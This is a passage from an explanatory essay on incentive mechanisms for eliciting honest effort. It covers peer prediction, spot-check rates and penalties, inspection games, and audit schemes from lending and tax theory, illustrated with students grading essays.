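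Even the lower figures would appeal to a company that pays experts far more than crowd workers. But they come from a simulation in which workers report whatever they see and their errors are independent given the true answer. Lazy workers guess at random, so they can't rely on a cue that their colleagues share, and a group of workers can't settle on the same answer for everything. Output agreement ranked near the top under these assumptions, even though it is the scheme that pays most when everybody writes "good".

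Xu and colleagues also test a narrower kind of equilibrium than Gao and colleagues do. They ask whether a worker would gain by changing her effort slightly while everyone else keeps working, but not whether all the workers would be better off doing something else. In a tournament with fixed prizes, all of them would be better off if nobody worked. A class in which everybody writes "good" without reading ties and shares the same prize money as a class that reads, so each student gains the effort she saves. The correction that made universal "good" worthless under ordinary payments does not prevent this. A student who reads while the others write "good" does not benefit either, since her average score under corrected agreement is still zero. With spot checks, she would match the assistant more often than her classmates and move up the ranking.

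Xu and colleagues propose a way to estimate the equivalence without trusted answers. An organiser takes real reports, replaces some of one worker's answers with random ones, and observes how far her score falls. This method has the same limitation, because it works only if careless workers answer at random. If they rely on a shared cue instead, their scores may rise.

### Honest reports under a tournament

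Tournaments also give individuals a new reason to misreport. Under a linear rule, a student who maximises her average score also maximises her average payment. When only the top rank earns a prize, she may prefer a strategy that lowers her average score but makes it more variable. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows how this can happen with the Peer Truth Serum. In the essay example, a match on "bad", the rarer grade, earns the higher reward. An honest student earns that reward on 28% of essays, while a student who always writes "bad" earns it on 44%. Always writing "bad" lowers her average reward, but it works better than honest grading if only the highest score on an essay counts.

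Zhang and Schoenebeck's remedy is to add random noise to every score before ranking the workers. With the noise, workers gain almost nothing from making their scores more variable, but a lower average still hurts them. They proved that, for normally distributed scores, enough noise makes honesty a worker's best strategy in a winner-take-all tournament when the others are honest. But noise also makes the scores less sensitive to effort. Noise with five times the standard deviation of the scores, which they describe as "reasonably small", would cut that sensitivity to about a fifth. In their simulations, most of the common scoring methods needed little noise, and tournaments remained much cheaper than linear payments even with the noise added.

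*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* instead looks for scores that reward honesty under any payment rule that gives more for a higher score. One simple method treats the score as a student's chance of winning a fixed prize. Her only aim is then to maximise that chance, but a single win or loss reveals little about her effort. Splitting the essays into groups and running a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost information about effort.

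The paper's new scheme for two-valued verdicts, enforced agreement, retains more of it. The teacher decides in advance how many grades of each kind a student should give, for instance half "good" and half "bad". If a student says "good" too often, the teacher changes some of those grades to "bad" at random before comparing them with a classmate's. A student who always writes "good" then matches a careful partner only half the time. But the guarantee assumes an honest partner. If half the essays are long and everyone grades by length, the grades already have the required proportions, so the teacher changes none of them and the students match every time.

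*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how many reporters must collude before they can expect to gain by jointly deviating from honesty. In one example with 100 reporters and a logarithmic scoring rule, at least 28 must take part to expect a gain before anyone has observed the item. In another example, with a different scoring rule, the minimum is 45 under a stricter standard: members must still expect to gain once they know their own signals. These minimums are reassuring when the danger is a small group of conspirators, but less so when there is a shared signal that takes little effort to observe, because a whole class can adopt it without discussing it.

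### Putting a price on cheap signals

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, tried to solve the problem of low-effort signals without any trusted answers. Their main assumption is that people who know more can predict the answers of people who know less. For example, most people will guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa, and someone who knows that the answer is Maine can predict that mistake. Similarly, a student who has read an essay carefully also knows its length and how well it is written. Xu and colleagues cite a later experiment with people that found evidence of this kind of hierarchy.

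Kong and Schoenebeck ask each grader to report her verdict on quality and, optionally, the cheaper impressions as well. They then pay for the information at each level separately, counting only what it adds to the levels below. If length is the lowest level, writing the next and quality the highest, a grader's payment is

α₁ × (what her reports reveal about a peer's impression of length)
+ α₂ × (what they reveal about the peer's impression of writing, once length is known)
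+ α₃ × (what they reveal about the peer's verdict on quality, once length and writing are known).

The quantities in brackets are mutual information, which is zero when two things are unrelated. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ let the organiser pay much more for knowledge of quality than for knowledge of length.

In their worked example there are ten graders, and half the essays are good. Four out of five good essays are well written, and four out of five bad ones are badly written. Length is unrelated to quality or writing, and is obvious to every grader. A grader judges the writing correctly 90% of the time but the quality only 70% of the time, so two graders agree on writing with probability 0.82 and on quality with probability 0.58. Ordinary corrected agreement would pay 0.32R for judging the writing and 0.08R for judging the quality. Two graders are efficient and the other eight find the work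 harder, as the last column of the table shows.

| What the grader observes | Information about the peer's view of length | Added information about writing | Added information about quality | Payment | Effort (efficient / other graders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 1 / 1 |
| length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 1.86 | 2 / 4 |
| length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 5.00 | 5 / 10 |

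Without separate weights, a grader who stops at the writing would earn almost 99% as much as one who judges the quality. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the cheapest weights that make full reading worthwhile for the two efficient graders. These are almost zero for length, 0.556 for writing and about 424 for quality. With these weights, the efficient graders earn just enough to cover their effort when they read in full. The other eight would lose by doing any of the work, so the organiser pays for two careful opinions and gets nothing from the rest.

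With several essays, the organiser can estimate these quantities by a method close to corrected agreement, except that she compares only essays that look alike at a glance. In the running example, essays A, B and C would all be long. Students who grade by length would call all three "good", and the deduction would cancel the reward. Careful readers would still earn about 0.173R on average, because length is unrelated to quality. The teacher doesn't need to know the statistics of the signals, but in this version she must know which low-effort signals the students have and how they are ordered. In another version, she can estimate the order from the reports, but she needs many essays to do so.

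The scheme guarantees that a grader does best to choose her effort sensibly and report honestly if she expects the others to do the same. It also requires at least two graders for whom reading in full is worth the effort. Even under these conditions, graders could still coordinate on a feature missing from the organiser's list, and the large weight on quality makes this very profitable. Suppose the graders report length and writing honestly but, in place of quality, report whether the title has an even number of letters. If half the titles do, and this has nothing to do with length or writing, their answers carry 0.693 units of information about one another instead of 0.0115. Under the payment formula, each would earn about 294 instead of 5.

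## How often to check and how hard to punish

A teacher who relies on spot checks has to choose how often to check and how much a student loses by failing a check. With R at stake on each essay, she has to have half of the reports checked, which is a lot of reading for an assistant. Economists study the same choice between inspecting often and punishing heavily in law enforcement, and the standard argument for punishing heavily dates from 1968.

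### Fewer checks and larger penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice. Suppose that an offence brings a gain of Y, that the offender is convicted with probability p, and that a conviction costs him f. His expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the value he places on money. If he cares only about his average payoff, this becomes Y − pf, so the threat depends only on the product of probability and penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as well as a certain loss of $100.

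Raising the probability of punishment costs more than raising the fine, because a higher probability requires more police, judges and juries, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. An authority that halves the probability and doubles the fine keeps the same deterrence and saves on enforcement. Repeating this step leads to a probability close to zero and an enormous fine. Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely.

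The argument carries over to the essays. Let c be the effort of reading one essay and S the amount a student loses if her verdict differs from the assistant's. The condition for checks alone is then

0.12pS ≥ c.

When c is 0.06R, doubling the stake from R to 2R halves the required rate from 0.50 to 0.25. A stake of 10R lowers it to 0.05, so the assistant reads about 15 of the class's 300 essays instead of the 150 required at a stake of R. The formula would also allow the teacher to use a rate of 0.01 with a stake of 50R.

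### How much a reporter can lose

In practice, there is usually a limit to how far the stakes can be raised. Zarkoob and colleagues point out that in real courses, the effort of grading and the credit available for it are often both fixed. Legal fines have a similar ceiling. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) assume that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, and note that if the harm exceeds that wealth, even taking all of it deters too little. Once the teacher has reached the largest stake she can impose, she can't reduce the checking rate any further.

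The teacher may be able to raise the stake by pooling credit across essays. If each student grades ten essays, with credit R at stake on each, the teacher could check one at random instead of about five, and deduct 5R if the student fails. Reading an essay then raises the student's average payoff by 0.1 × 0.12 × 5R = 0.06R, which just covers the effort. The assistant does about a fifth of the work, and no student loses more than half of her credit. But a careful student has a 32% chance of losing that half over a single honest disagreement.

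Xu and colleagues observe that limited liability generally rules out the harsh punishments that would otherwise let a company motivate crowd workers with very few checks. A large prize can partly replace the fine. If the company pays S to a worker who passes a check and nothing to anyone else, the difference between passing and failing is still S, and no worker owes money. In the essay example, a careful worker earns 0.68pS on average, or about 5.7 times the effort of reading, whatever the checking rate. At a rate of 0.05, though, the prize has to be 167 times the effort, and only about one careful report in 29 earns it.

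The company could instead pay S for every report except those that fail a check, but this is much more expensive. The average payment rises from about 14 times the effort at a checking rate of 0.50 to about 164 times at 0.05. Still, limited liability doesn't by itself force a company to check often, as long as it can offer very large prizes and workers value a small chance of one at its average worth.

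### When careful reporters fail the check

Severe penalties would do little damage if only careless people suffered them. Polinsky and Shavell analyse a rule that punishes only people who fall short of a required standard. If enforcement is certain and accurate, a heavy enough penalty leads everyone to meet the standard, so nobody is punished.

The teacher sees only whether a student's verdict differs from the assistant's, not whether the student met the standard. A careful student differs from the assistant on 32% of checked essays, compared with 44% for a student who writes "good" without reading. If the incentives work and the whole class reads carefully, the students who lose credit will all have read carefully too.

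A careful student's average loss is the same for any mix of checks and penalties that keeps the incentive constant. Any such mix has pS = c/0.12, so the average loss per essay is 0.32c/0.12, or about 2.7 times the effort of reading it. As the checking rate falls, losses become rarer but larger. The table gives losses as multiples of the effort of reading one essay.

| Checking rate | Loss for a failed check | Chance that a careful student loses it | Her average loss | Standard deviation of her loss |
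|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17 | 16% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 8% | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.10 | 83 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.05 | 167 | 1.6% | 2.7 | 20.9 |

The teacher can offset the average loss by adding 2.7 units to everyone's payment, but payments will still vary as much as before.

More accurate checks help with both problems. If the trusted answers were always right, a careful student would match them 80% of the time, and a student who always wrote "good" would match them 60% of the time. The advantage of reading would rise from 0.12 to 0.20, so with R at stake the required rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.30. A careful student's average loss would fall from 2.7 times her effort to equal her effort. A teacher who wanted only to minimise the cost of checking should therefore prefer perfect answers if each costs less than five-thirds as much as an ordinary one.

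Direct evidence of effort would be better still, but few graders leave such clear evidence. Zarkoob and colleagues describe a model by Wang and others in which assistants can see whether a student made an effort. In the essay example, such an assistant would need to check only 6% of reports with R at stake, and careful students would lose nothing.

Stigler makes a related point that courts encourage crime when they convict innocent people, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to gain by obeying the law. In the condition for reading, this effect appears as the small difference between 0.44 and 0.32. If honest disagreements became more common and halved that difference to 0.06, the teacher would have to double either the rate or the stake.

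Stigler suggests treating the choice of a penalty as statistical inference, in which the authority estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of behaviour. This would mean waiting for a pattern of failures before punishing anyone, which might seem fairer, but for the essays the sample would have to be large. Over 60 checks, a careful student fails about 19 times and a student who always writes "good" about 26 times, a gap of roughly two standard deviations. No student in an ordinary course grades that many essays, but a crowd worker easily might.

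### The cost of risk

The running example has so far assumed that students care only about their average payoff, and the table matters little to such students. A risk-averse student would accept a somewhat lower average payoff to avoid a small chance of a very large loss.

Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for rare checks. A risk-averse offender fears a small chance of a ruinous fine more than its average cost would suggest, so an authority that lowers the probability of detection and raises the fine in proportion saves money and deters somewhat more. But Becker minimised a social loss made up of the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishments, with no separate term for the burden of living with risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, included that burden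 and found that the best fine could be well below the maximum, with a correspondingly higher probability of detection.

A small calculation shows why. Measure all costs in multiples of the effort of reading an essay, and suppose that each check costs the teacher 10 units. Suppose also that a student wants compensation equal to 1% of the variance of her loss. The variance works out at 22.2/p − 7.1, so the cost per report, leaving out the average loss that is the same at every rate, is

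10p + 0.222/p − 0.071.

The cost is about 5.4 at a checking rate of 0.50, nearly all of it from checking, and about 4.9 at a rate of 0.05, nearly all of it from risk. It is lowest, about 2.9, at a rate of 0.15 with a stake of about 56 units, and it rises to more than 22 at a rate of 0.01. The exact optimum depends on the invented figures, and a risk-averse student would need a slightly smaller stake than the calculation assumes. But for anyone who dislikes variance, the risk term grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so the teacher should not make checks extremely rare.

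Becker had other reasons for not making punishment as harsh as possible. Judges commonly believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He showed that in his model this is true only of people who like risk, and that for them the best policy combines a moderate probability with a finite penalty. Whether certainty does matter more is an empirical question. He also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A teacher who would have to fail a diligent student over one disputed essay may well hesitate too, and students who expect this will take the threat less seriously.

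### Leaving something to lose

Maximum penalties for small offences also leave no way to punish larger ones more heavily. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. He called the extra deterrent against a more serious offence marginal deterrence, and argued that expected penalties should rise with seriousness. Part of that rise can come from a higher chance of detection, since the state pursues major crimes more persistently than minor ones.

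A teacher can run into this problem if she takes the same large amount of credit from a student however many checks the student fails. Suppose that each student grades ten essays, that the teacher checks each report independently with probability 0.10, and that a student who fails one or more checks loses 6.9R. A student who reads every essay avoids the penalty 72.2% of the time. Skipping one essay lowers that chance to 71.3%, which raises her expected loss by about 0.062R and saves her 0.06R of effort, so she is better off reading all ten. Skipping all ten lowers the chance to 63.8%, which raises her expected loss by about 0.58R and saves her 0.60R of effort, so she is better off reading none.

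The penalty deters less as skipped essays add up because a student can suffer it only once. The more essays she has skipped, the more likely she is to lose the 6.9R anyway, and the less another skipped essay adds to her risk. Every skipped essay would add the same amount to the expected loss if each failure carried a separate penalty, or if the teacher checked exactly one essay in ten, as in the scheme above.

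The same reasoning applies to finer grading scales. On a five-point scale, a teacher who deducts the maximum when a student is one point away from the assistant's grade has nothing more to deduct from a student who is four points away. Smaller deductions for near misses give even a hurried student some reason to look at the essay. They also reduce what careful students lose when they honestly disagree with the assistant, although they weaken the incentive to get the grade exactly right.

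### When the inspector decides afterwards

So far, the teacher has announced a checking rate and kept to it. Suppose instead that she decides whether to check each report after the students submit it. She will want to check when many students are cheating and save the assistant's time when few are. The students will want to cheat only if she rarely checks. Economists call this an inspection game.

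In this example, a reporter gains 1 if he cheats without being checked and loses 4 if a check catches him. The inspector loses 1 whenever she checks and 10 if she misses cheating. A check prevents the loss of 10. For simplicity, checks are always accurate. Each cell gives the reporter's payoff and then the inspector's.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter cheats | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |
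| Reporter is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the reporter is honest, and she then has no reason to check. If she never checks, he cheats, and she then wants to check. In the only equilibrium both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

- If the inspector checks with probability q, cheating earns the reporter (1 − q) − 4q. This equals the zero he gets from honesty when q = 1/5, so she checks 20% of the time.
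- If the reporter cheats with probability x, leaving a report unchecked costs the inspector 10x on average, while checking it costs her 1. The two are equal when x = 1/10, so he cheats 10% of the time.

If the fine rises from 4 to 9, the reporter is indifferent when (1 − q) − 9q = 0, so the inspector checks 10% of the time, half as often as before. The reporter still cheats 10% of the time, because the fine does not enter the inspector's own calculation.

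Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for any game of the same form and used it against Becker's approach. He gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because rain does not respond to the decision. A driver who treats the chance of meeting a police patrol the same way forgets that the police respond to how people drive. Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine may reduce speeding for a while. But the police then have less reason to patrol, and as they cut back, speeding returns to its old level.

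Rewards for honesty also fail to reduce cheating, for the same reason. Suppose a third party pays the reporter 5 whenever a check finds him honest, while the fine stays at 4. The inspector again checks 10% of the time instead of 20%, and cheating stays at 10%. Tsebelis concluded that a policy meant to reduce cheating has to change the inspector's payoffs. For example, if each check cost her 0.5 instead of 1, cheating would fall to 5%.

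Higher fines don't lower the inspector's total cost in this equilibrium. With a fine of 4, she spends 0.2 per report on checks and loses 0.8 from the cheating she misses. With a fine of 9, she spends 0.1 and loses 0.9, so the total is 1 in both cases.

Tsebelis's result started a long argument. In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single encounter between two players was an adequate model. Bianco thought the game should be repeated. Tsebelis (1993) answered part of the criticism in *Penalty and Crime*, reporting that the result also holds when the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs and, in another model, when they have more than two options. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that the result holds in some situations and not others, depending on how the players' choices are connected.

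Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, found narrower limits on the result. When both sides act at the same time, it holds only if the set of policies is discrete and the changes in payoffs are small enough. In the example, if the penalty were cut so far that a reporter still came out 0.5 ahead after being caught, he would cheat every time, and cheating would rise from 10% to 100%. They also found that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first, which is the case that matters most for spot checks.

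### Committing to a rate

Suppose the inspector commits in advance to checking slightly more than 20% of reports, and the reporter knows it. With a fine of 4, cheating loses him money on average, so he stops. The inspector spends about 0.2 per report on checks and loses nothing to cheating, compared with a total cost of 1 when she decides afterwards whether to check. If the fine rises to 9, she needs to check only slightly more than 10% of reports, and her cost falls to about 0.1. Commitment therefore restores Becker's trade-off, in which a larger fine lets the inspector check less often.

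Tsebelis considered a police force that moves first and argued that it would end up at the same rates. If it patrolled more than the equilibrium required, the public would stop offending and the police would want to cut back. This argument assumes that the police remain free to change their patrol rate. The reporter's honesty depends on the inspector having committed to a rate of checking that she can't later reduce.

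However, once everyone reports honestly, a teacher has a reason to check less, because each check lowers her payoff by 1 and finds nothing. After announcing a rate of 0.50 and receiving plausible grades, she may decide to skip the checks. Students who expect this are back in the inspection game, where a larger stake lets the teacher check less often but doesn't lead students to read more essays.

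She can make the promise more credible by hiring the assistant for a fixed number of hours beforehand and drawing the essays by public lottery. A company that uses crowd workers can go further with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed among the ordinary ones. It pays for the trusted answers before the workers start, so it saves almost nothing by not using them.

Commitment has a drawback if circumstances change or if the inspector could repair the harm afterwards. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) studies an enforcer who can still remedy the harm from a violation and must choose between committing herself first and staying flexible. Similarly, when a student's grade looks wrong, the teacher can have the assistant read the essay, which both tests the student and corrects the grade. A fixed lottery may instead send the assistant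 to essays where a second reading is of little use.

An inspector with the wrong incentives can also benefit from moving first. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, examined a version of the game in which the inspector can lead, and found that rewarding inspectors can increase offending. This could happen, for example, with the figures above. If the inspector received 10 for every cheat she caught and lost nothing from those she missed, she would do best to commit to a checking rate just below 20%, because every reporter would then cheat and she would earn about 1.8 per report after paying for the checks. A teacher should therefore pay her assistant for reading essays rather than for finding students who got them wrong.

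## Choosing which reports to check

So far the teacher has checked every report at the same rate, whatever grade it contains. This wastes checks when people tend to lie in one direction. A taxpayer gains by understating her income and loses by overstating it, so auditing people who report high incomes does little to keep anyone honest. In the essay example, a student who doesn't read does better by writing "good" than "bad", because the assistant says "good" more often. The teacher needs a rate of 0.50 to make reading as attractive as always writing "good", but 0.25 would be enough to deter a student from always writing "bad", because "bad" matches the assistant's grade on only 44% of checks. A uniform rate has to be high enough to deter the most tempting shortcut, which makes it higher than necessary for the others.

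Economists first studied where to direct checks in models of lending, insurance and taxation, in which everyone who lies wants to appear poor.

### Lending against an income that only the borrower sees

In models of costly state verification, one party can pay to check whether another's report is true. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) used such a model to explain why real contracts are so simple. A bond pays the same amount whether the firm has a good year or an excellent one, and an insurance policy with a deductible doesn't cover small losses. If both sides could see everything, they would usually do better with a contract whose payments depended more closely on the size of the gain or loss.

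Townsend supposed that only the borrower sees how much a project earns. Before it starts, the two sides agree on which outcomes will lead to a check and what the borrower will pay in each case. Two conditions keep the borrower honest:

1. He must owe the same amount after every outcome that goes unchecked. If the contract asked for 50 after one such outcome and 40 after another, he would always report the second.
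2. When there is a check, his payment plus the cost of the check must come to less than that fixed amount. Otherwise he would pay the fixed amount and avoid the check.

The contract therefore specifies a fixed payment and the outcomes in which the lender checks the firm's report and accepts less. Townsend proved, under some further assumptions, that the outcomes checked are always the lowest ones. A firm that can pay its debt does so, and the lender checks only firms that say they can't.

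Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed that in a simple model of lending the best contract is standard debt. The borrower repays a fixed sum if he can, and if he says he can't, the lender checks and takes whatever there is. Taking everything reduces how often she has to check. Suppose the borrower's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the lender needs to collect 32 on average, before the cost of checking. If she takes everything after a default, a promised repayment of 40 is enough, and she has to check 40% of the time. If she took only half of the income after a default, the promised repayment would have to be about 53, and she would have to check about 53% of the time. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, sketches the general proof. Any other contract that collects as much must set a higher repayment,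 so the borrower fails to meet it more often.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides know beforehand how likely each income is, but only the borrower sees the actual income without paying for a check.
- A check always reveals the true income.
- The borrower can't pay more than he has.
- Both sides care only about their average payoff.
- The lender checks a given claim either always or never.
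- Both sides keep to the contract, even though the lender knows that an honest borrower who claims to be poor really is poor.

If the borrower dislikes risk, the lender still checks only low incomes but may let the borrower keep some of the money. Townsend found that when the lender is risk-neutral and checking has a fixed cost, the best contract leaves the borrower with the same amount whatever income a check reveals, much as insurance would.

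Gale and Hellwig found that even under the best debt contract, a borrower who has some chance of a costly bankruptcy invests less than he would if the lender could see his income for free.

### Checking only some of the low reports

Requiring the lender to either always or never check a given claim is expensive. Suppose a borrower earns either 100 or 20, and owes 50 if he earns 100 and 20 if he earns 20. Under the debt contract, the lender checks every borrower who reports 20.

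Now let her check such a report with probability p, and take everything from a borrower she catches lying. A borrower with 100 who tells the truth keeps 50. If he reports 20, he keeps 80 when there is no check and nothing when there is one. He does at least as well by telling the truth if

50 ≥ 80(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.375.

The lender can therefore leave 62.5% of the low reports unchecked and still collect the full amount from every borrower. If the two incomes are equally likely and a check costs 8, her average spending on checks falls from 4 per loan to 1.5. Checking high reports at the same rate would double her spending to 3 without deterring anyone, because a borrower with 20 cannot pretend to have 100 and pay 50.

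The penalty lets the lender check fewer reports. If a caught liar had to pay only the 50 he owed, he would lose nothing by lying, and the lender would have to check every low report. If he had to pay 60, she would have to check 75% of them.

Townsend proved the general point for two possible incomes in the same paper that explained debt. If the lender checks every low report and a liar loses everything, lying is much worse for the borrower than honesty, so the lender can slightly reduce the probability of a check without tempting anyone to lie. He called this "a major criticism" of the simpler scheme, and mentioned that bank inspectors and tax authorities already choose some audits at random.

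### Refunds for honest people

With more than two incomes, the best scheme checks different reports at different rates. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) studied a collector who wants money from people whose wealth she can't see, such as a tax authority, a head office, or the bandits who demand tribute from a village in Akira Kurosawa's film. She can't take more than a person has, and she can't make a net payment to anyone.

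In their example, half of the people have an income of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. An audit costs 1. The following scheme leaves the collector with the most money after paying for audits.

| Reported income | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

Someone with an income of 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. If she claims to have 2, she keeps 1 when she escapes an audit, which happens 80% of the time, so she again averages 0.8. If she claims to have 1, she keeps 2 with probability 40%, which also averages 0.8. The collector's net revenue is 1.10 per person. If the collector instead demanded a fixed sum, and took everything from people who couldn't afford it, the net revenue would be at most 1.00 per person.

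Border and Sobel proved that several features of this example hold generally for people who care only about their average payoff. As reported income rises, audits become less likely and payments increase, and the highest report never leads to an audit. An audit never leaves an honest person worse off, and often earns her a refund.

The refund works because a liar can't collect it. A person with an income of 2 hands over 2 and has a 20% chance of getting it all back, so she pays 1.6 on average. If the collector instead charged her a flat 1.6, someone with an income of 3 who claimed to have 2 would also pay only 1.6 unless she was audited, and the collector would have to audit 43% of reports of 2 to deter the lie.

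Without a limit on refunds, the collector could offer very large refunds with a tiny probability, and her net revenue would approach 1.125. Border and Sobel rule this out by requiring that she never pay people more than she took from them. This limit serves the same purpose as a cap on penalties.

Under the scheme, people with the lowest income face the most audits and lose everything they have, because everyone else wants to imitate their report. In practice, "low" can mean low for someone's occupation or neighbourhood, because a tax authority can set separate rates for each group it can identify.

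Border and Sobel also discuss related work by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png on people who dislike risk. Honest people still prefer to be audited, but the collector's use of extreme payments now has a drawback, because uncertainty about payments is a burden. Border and Sobel could not say whether audit rates would still fall steadily as reported income rose.

Ordinary debt is common even though random checks are much cheaper. One explanation is that random schemes with refunds require more trust. Bandits who have just paid for an audit would rather keep the villagers' money than return it. Border and Sobel show that if the bandits always take everything after an audit, they can do no better than to audit each report either always or never. In the example, their net revenue then falls back to 1.00. Villamil describes a related result that she proved with Stefan Krasa. When the parties can renegotiate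 a contract later, debt can be the best arrangement even if random checks are possible, because a debt contract reveals little about the borrower's income and so leaves less to renegotiate.

### Choosing who receives something

When people compete for a grant or a job, they exaggerate upwards, so the high claims are the ones worth checking. The organiser often can't fine an applicant who lied and can only refuse the grant.

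In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman found the best rule for this problem when applicants' values are independent of one another. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) describes it as the favoured-agent mechanism. The organiser chooses a favourite applicant and announces a threshold. If no other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favourite gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the organiser checks the applicant whose claim is highest after subtracting the checking cost, and awards them the grant if the claim is true.

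Suppose that two research groups want one grant, that the value of each project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a check costs 0.08. The first group is the favourite. If the second group claims a value of t, the better of the two projects is worth (1 + t²)/2 on average. Comparing the claims and checking the winner is worthwhile when

(1 + t²)/2 − 0.08 ≥ 0.5, so t ≥ 0.4.

The funder therefore gives the first group the grant without a check whenever the second group claims less than 0.4, which happens 40% of the time. Her average payoff is about 0.61, compared with 0.59 if she always checked the higher claim and 0.50 if she never checked. Neither group can gain by exaggerating, because the first group's own claim doesn't affect whether it wins without a check, and in every other case the winner has to pass one.

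Later papers have changed the assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* considers an organiser who doesn't know how likely the different values are. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) includes the case of a single applicant, in which the organiser can also keep the item for another use. She should then either give the item away without any check, or check every claim that exceeds the value of the other use by more than the cost of checking and reject all other claims.

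*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) limits the number of checks instead of giving each check a cost, which is closer to the position of a teacher whose assistant works fixed hours. An organiser divides a budget among n people who all want as much as possible, but can audit only k of them. The best mechanism randomly audits people who report a need above a cutoff and deliberately changes the amounts people receive.

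### Two grades and two checking rates

The checks in all these models reveal the truth, but the teacher's trusted answers are sometimes wrong. Also, a student who hasn't read an essay doesn't know which grade would be a lie, so he could guess either one. The teacher therefore has to check reports of both grades, whereas a lender doesn't have to check borrowers who pay in full.

Zarkoob and colleagues worked out the best rates for two-valued grades. In their scheme, a student earns R if a check takes place and his grade matches the assistant's, and nothing otherwise, so an unchecked report earns nothing. Let g be the checking rate for reports of "good" and b the rate for reports of "bad". From the running example, a careful student and the assistant both say "good" on 40% of essays and both say "bad" on 28%. In units of R, a student's average payoffs are:

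- 0.40g + 0.28b − 0.06 for reading and reporting honestly
- 0.56g for always writing "good"
- 0.44b for always writing "bad"

Reading is at least as good as always writing "good" if 0.40g + 0.28b − 0.06 ≥ 0.56g, or

0.28b − 0.16g ≥ 0.06.

It is at least as good as always writing "bad" if 0.40g + 0.28b − 0.06 ≥ 0.44b, or

0.40g − 0.16b ≥ 0.06.

Raising either rate makes it more attractive to write that grade without reading, so the other rate has to rise too. The lowest rates that satisfy both conditions are g ≈ 0.31 and b ≈ 0.39, where both conditions hold with equality. These rates are well below the uniform rate of 0.50.

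At these rates a student earns about 0.171R whether he reads, always writes "good" or always writes "bad", so the teacher should again set them slightly higher. Once he has read an essay, he also does best to report what he thinks. If he thinks it is bad, for example, an honest report earns him about 0.25R on average, while writing "good" earns about 0.11R.

The rarer grade gets the higher checking rate because a check in this scheme is a chance to win. A blind guess of "good" is right 56% of the time and a blind guess of "bad" only 44%. To make the two guesses equally unattractive, the teacher has to check "good" and "bad" reports at rates in the ratio of 44 to 56. With a uniform rate of 0.50, always writing "bad" would earn 0.22R and reading 0.28R, so she would be checking more often than necessary to deter the less tempting guess.

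Which grade must be checked more often depends on what a student receives for an unchecked report. Suppose that every student receives R unless he fails a check. Checks then work by taking that payment away, so the grade that is safer to guess must be checked more often. The same calculation gives rates of about 0.39 for "good" and 0.31 for "bad", which reverses the order above. The fixed payment for an unchecked report cancelled out under a uniform rate, but when the rates differ, the teacher has to choose the payment and the rates together.

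Checking the two kinds of report at different rates can also motivate students when the effort of reading exceeds 0.12R, the most that a uniform rate can overcome. If the effort were worth 0.15R, for example, the teacher could check about 97% of the reports that say "bad" and 76% of those that say "good". Withholding some rewards for "good" makes the better guess less profitable. This works until the effort reaches about 0.154R.

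Zarkoob and colleagues extended the result to graders and assistants who differ in accuracy. If the assistant in the example were always right, the rates would fall to about 0.17 for "good" and 0.25 for "bad", compared with a uniform rate of 0.30. But the teacher has to know how accurate everyone is, and the proof covers only two possible grades.

### Leaving a trusted answer unused

Several students usually grade the same essay, and the assistant can check them all by reading it once. The teacher can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each essay. She checks the students who wrote "good" if the number is below 0.306 and those who wrote "bad" if it is below 0.389. The assistant reads the essay if any student needs to be checked.

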